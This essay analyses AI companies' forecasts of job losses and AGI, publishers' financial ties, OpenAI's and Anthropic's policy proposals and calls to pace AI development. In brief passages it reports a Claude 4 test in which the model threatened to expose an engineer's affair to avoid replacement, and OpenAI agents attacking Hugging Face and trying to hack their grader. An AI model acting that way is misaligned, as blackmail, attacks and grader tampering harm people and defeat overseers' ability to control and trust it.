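These are good reasons to give executives' forecasts less weight, but they don't show that the forecasts are false, since a company can profit from a forecast that is also true. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay's argument that who benefits from belief in AGI is a more fundamental question than whether AGI is coming. That priority may suit someone studying the power of AI companies, but a labour ministry deciding whether to build a new benefits system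 has to ask both who benefits from the belief and whether AGI is coming.

Investors who believe AGI is near pay for the computing power that could bring it closer, but money can't guarantee a scientific result. A planner should treat investment as one cause of progress and measure the progress separately.

People who doubt or fear AI have interests too. Marcus has long promoted a different approach to building AI, and Read sells subscriptions to his newsletter. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Freethink argues that reporters should name the people who fund groups that warn of human extinction, including the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. News outlets also gain from alarming stories. Freethink reports that a Guardian article about AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one about its best-case scenarios.

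Karpf proposes scrutinising a prediction more closely when more money and power depend on it. This makes sense for a reporter with limited time, since a mistaken forecast behind a multibillion-dollar government contract can do far more harm than one in a newsletter.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Publishers have financial ties to AI companies. By April 2025 The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, while The Atlantic and Vox Media, which owns New York magazine, had agreed to license articles to OpenAI. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, argued that publishers had been wrong to change their work to suit Facebook, whereas a licence would pay them for what they already produced.

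Read thought such a deal was probably the smart choice for managers, but not necessarily for writers. He had asked Vox Media to leave his New York article about low-quality AI content out of its licence. Its lawyers told him he could not opt out or find out how OpenAI would use his work, and he signed because he needed the money. He understood that OpenAI was offering publishers $1–5 million for their archives, and he estimated that his article was worth between $5 and $50 to the company.

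These ties don't explain the coverage in any simple way. Klein and Roose took imminent AGI seriously while their employer was suing OpenAI. The Atlantic warned about job losses despite its deal, and Read criticised the industry after signing a contract that let OpenAI use his work. These few cases don't rule out influence, because the money could affect less visible decisions, such as which investigations editors fund. A lawsuit also creates a financial interest, because a publisher seeking damages may gain if a court believes AI is very valuable.

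Readers could judge this better if articles about AI mentioned the publisher's deals and lawsuits, and if publishers disclosed how much AI companies pay them and what those companies do with the articles. Read asked for the same information on behalf of writers and editors.

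## AI companies' own scenarios, and the difference between planning and endorsement

AI companies gain far more than publishers do if people believe that AI will soon do most work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such futures and advised governments on how to prepare for them. Officials can use this material without supporting either company, as long as they can distinguish the evidence from the marketing.

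### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports the interview, in which he also thought a cure for cancer and 10% annual growth could coincide with 20% unemployment.

The first of those five years has passed and American unemployment is still near 4%, but the forecast can't be ruled out until May 2030. Its two numbers should also be judged separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that entry-level office jobs were a tenth of all jobs. If half of them disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by five percentage points, to about 9%. It could reach 20% only if many experienced or manual workers lost their jobs too.

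In *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs*, Atkinson (2025) rejected the warning and recalled a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers that 47% of American employment was at risk from new technologies. Unemployment is low thirteen years after that estimate, which is a good reason not to treat "at risk" as "about to disappear", though the software of 2013 couldn't write programs or draft contracts.

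In May, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his story. In June, Amodei called lasting job losses "undesirable and dangerous" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and said there was a "decent possibility" of them, but he did not repeat the unemployment figure. He still thinks AI may move too fast for the usual recovery, in which cheaper services create new demand and new jobs.

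Anthropic's economists are more cautious than Amodei was in his 2025 warning. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9% in 2030, near the bottom of Amodei's range. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, even this would probably require self-improving AI and very rapid adoption. The company's survey of the public was close to the middle scenario, with employment in office and professional work about 4% lower by 2030, as Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* reports. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to become extremely good but to spread more slowly than people think, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Because these views differ, anyone who cites "Anthropic's forecast" has to specify which person or study it comes from.

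Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a March 2025 submission to the White House in which Anthropic expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The Redwood researcher was sceptical of this forecast. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that such systems were likely if the trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028, roughly six to eighteen months later than the earlier forecast.

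### What the companies propose

Amodei would match the response to the scale of the job losses. He would start with better government data, then add wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. His wage insurance would pay the whole difference between the old salary and the new one, so the bookkeeper whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $15,000 a year. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would give long-term income support to a large part of the workforce. He also wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models before release and the government to be able to block dangerous ones, following the example of American aviation regulation.

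Paying for this support is harder. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models, and Axios thought it could eventually raise trillions of dollars. Anthropic's economists estimate that in the extreme scenario, keeping office and professional workers' incomes where they would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts American GDP in that scenario at $44.4 trillion, so the transfers would cost about $4 trillion a year. A 3% tax would raise that much only if AI companies' revenue were $133 trillion, three times American GDP. Support on this scale would need much broader taxes, and by June 2026 Amodei was also suggesting higher taxes on capital gains.

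OpenAI published its proposals in April 2026 in a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that announces it, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They include:

- higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour
- a public wealth fund that pays its returns directly to citizens
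- trials of a 32-hour week at full pay
- benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and safety nets that start automatically when AI disrupts employment
- a "right to AI", meaning affordable access for schools, workers and small businesses
- faster expansion of the electricity grid

The first item would cost OpenAI's owners money, while the last two would bring the company customers and power. The wealth fund could hurt or help OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the paper doesn't specify how the fund would be financed, and the fund would invest partly in AI companies. Citizens would then share in the industry's profits, but their government would have a financial reason not to regulate it too strictly.

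### Reasons to discount the forecasts, and reasons not to

Predictions of widespread automation help justify the large sums companies spend on AI. Citadel Securities put AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, its owners have to recover $130 billion a year from that one year's investment, before running costs and profit. If an AI system that does a $100,000 job sells for $20,000 a year, the companies would need to replace 6.5 million workers to recover that amount. They could also recover it by charging 100 million workers $1,300 a year each for a useful assistant, but investors may find that less appealing than a system that does the whole job.

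Both companies were also expecting to list on the stock market. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points to the pressure of OpenAI's coming listing, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions Anthropic's. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics see OpenAI's ideas as a cover for avoiding regulation. Read made a similar complaint about journalists who announce AGI.

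The companies also publish unflattering findings, though some are less damaging than they seem. Shortly before Amodei's 2025 warning, Anthropic disclosed that in a test its Claude 4 model had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. That was embarrassing, but it also made the product look formidable. OpenAI's admission that its agents succeed at only 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours is better evidence of candour, because it makes the product look weaker. Amodei rejects the popular industry view that AI needs "better marketing". He thinks people worry because the risks are real.

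Some people with no stake in the companies reach similar conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. On jobs, Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes OpenAI's safety nets, which resemble the think tank's own proposal to expand unemployment programmes for all workers, not only those who can prove that AI took their job. But agreement about a remedy is little evidence of when AI will automate work, because stronger unemployment insurance would be useful in an ordinary recession too.

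### Four separate claims

Arguments about whether to "take AI seriously" often run together four claims:

1. AI may become powerful soon.
2. That would be good.
3. These companies should be the ones to build it.
4. Their policy proposals, or the prices of their shares, deserve support.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence in it, accepts the first claim and plainly doubts the third. An investor could accept the first three and still not buy the companies' shares, because if several companies offer equally good AI, competition will push prices down and customers will get most of the benefit.

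Planners need to accept only the first claim, and only as a possibility. The labour ministry's pilot programme was better than doing nothing once the probability of the fast future reached about 8%, and that calculation does not depend on whether powerful AI would be good, who builds it or what OpenAI is worth. Two ministries that agree on the losses and the probability should make the same choice, even if one hopes the companies succeed and the other hopes they fail.

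### How planning could still help the companies

The ministry's calculation is incomplete because it treats *p*, the probability of the fast future, as something the ministry can't change. Companies benefit when everyone reasons this way. In 2025 Amodei compared AI to a train, telling Axios that nobody could stop it and that the only useful move was to steer it. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the transition "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Zvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was narrowing the range of actions people would consider. Eight months later Amodei wrote that companies must slow down. A ministry that had taken his word that the speed of AI was fixed would not have considered a slowdown, which he now recommends.

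The ministry can put a value on that option if it asks what would change *p*. With the pilot, its expected loss is 5 + 35*p*, which is 15.5 at a probability of 30% and 12 at 20%. A rule that slowed AI enough to cut the probability from 30% to 20% would therefore be worth up to 3.5 units, or 70% of the 5 units the ministry loses by running the pilot in a slow future.

Planning can also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. They take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the sole focus. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, it becomes a constraint on every other policy, when AGI should be treated as one outcome that policy can promote or avoid.

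They are especially critical of the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any present harm. They think this suits AI companies very well. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it destroys humanity, profits no longer matter, so neither outcome threatens the business now. Discrimination by algorithms, the treatment of the workers who train AI and the spread of data centres do threaten it.

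The argument about arithmetic doesn't apply to most planning for job losses, which concerns a limited number of people in the next decade. At a probability of 1%, the labour ministry's pilot isn't worth funding. Job losses aren't a convenient risk for the companies either, since the obvious remedies include taxing those companies. The point about attention is harder to answer. Officials who spend a year on superintelligence can't spend that year investigating a hiring system that rejects disabled applicants. Loi and colleagues don't measure how much attention AGI has displaced. They mention $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but nobody knows whether that money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A ministry could reduce the conflict by starting with preparations that also help people now, such as benefits that don't depend on having an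 employer.

### Four tests for a scenario

These objections suggest four things to check before using anyone's scenario.

- **Independent evidence.** People with no stake in the outcome should be able to support the main assumptions.
- **A slow or failed future.** Without one, a reader can't tell which preparations would be wasted if AI disappointed.
- **Disclosed interests.** Readers should know who paid for the work and what the authors would gain if people believed it.
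- **Restraint or refusal.** The options should include slowing AI, limiting its use or deciding not to build it. Otherwise the scenario has already settled the most important political question.

The table applies them to OpenAI's paper and to the British government's five scenarios for 2030.

| Test | OpenAI's paper | British scenarios (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Some, for longer tasks but not for superintelligence | Mostly, though one METR date is doubtful |
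| Slow or failed future | Not as a starting point | A slow one, but no failure |
| Disclosed interests | Yes, but funded research needs watching | Yes |
| Restraint or refusal | Weak | Left out, but officials can add it |

According to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, OpenAI's paper assumes that the transition to superintelligence is already under way, with AI moving from tasks that take hours to projects that take months. METR's trends support the part about longer tasks, at least in software, but they don't show that superintelligence will follow. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) notes that superintelligence doesn't yet exist.

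Some of the proposals make sense even if the assumption behind them is wrong. Safety nets that start only when AI disrupts employment would cost little if it doesn't. Expanding the grid faster is riskier, because someone has to pay for the power lines before anyone knows how much electricity AI will need.

OpenAI's name on the cover makes its interest in its own paper obvious, but that interest may be less obvious in the research that follows. The company offered grants of up to $100,000, plus credits for using its models, to people who develop the paper's ideas and related ones. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists some of the funded projects, including a European think tank's plan to design a practical framework for the "right to AI". Publishing the list is good practice, but a minister who reads the think tank's report in 2027 may never have seen it, so the report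 itself should name the funder.

The nearest thing to restraint in the paper is a set of "containment playbooks" for rogue AI, which The Next Web (2026) mentions. The playbooks deal with a dangerous system that already exists.

The British scenarios do better but still have gaps. AI improves a good deal even in Slow Burn, so none of the five covers a future in which it fails to. Officials can add a ban or a limit on the pace of AI to any of the scenarios, but nothing prompts them to. A careful set of scenarios can also lose its strengths when people use it selectively, as happened when the health department set Slow Burn aside.

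### The calls to slow down

In 2026 AI companies began to ask for restraint, which makes it harder to distinguish planning from endorsement. "Pacing the Frontier", a signed July statement that Clark printed in his newsletter, says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

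Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

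1. Companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A slower pace would also help labour ministries. On METR's middle trend, the time horizon takes about 16 months to grow from 12 hours to 160 hours. At half that speed it would take 32 months, which would give a ministry 16 more months, most of the time it needs to build a new benefits system.

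OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and his company promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. He adds that some readers took the essay for marketing before Anthropic's share sale, and others thought it nowhere near enough.

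The proposal does fairly well on independent evidence because METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, though the 6-to-12-month estimate is Amodei's own. It passes only half of the last test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which leaves the decision to a company that would lose most of its value by stopping.

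Critics can still support parts of the plan for their own reasons. A year earlier, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team had asked for independent auditors during training, and their request did not depend on approving of Anthropic. But evaluators are useful only if they can publish what they find, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show that companies may not let them. The tighter controls on chips for China that Amodei also wants and the price of Anthropic's shares are separate questions.

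Who gains from a speed limit also depends on its design. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of a rival. If a law halves everyone's rate of progress, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead doubles. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leader would certainly keep its advantage under this kind of limit. If the law instead barred every company from going beyond the leader's present level until evaluators had finished their work, the rival could catch up in six months.
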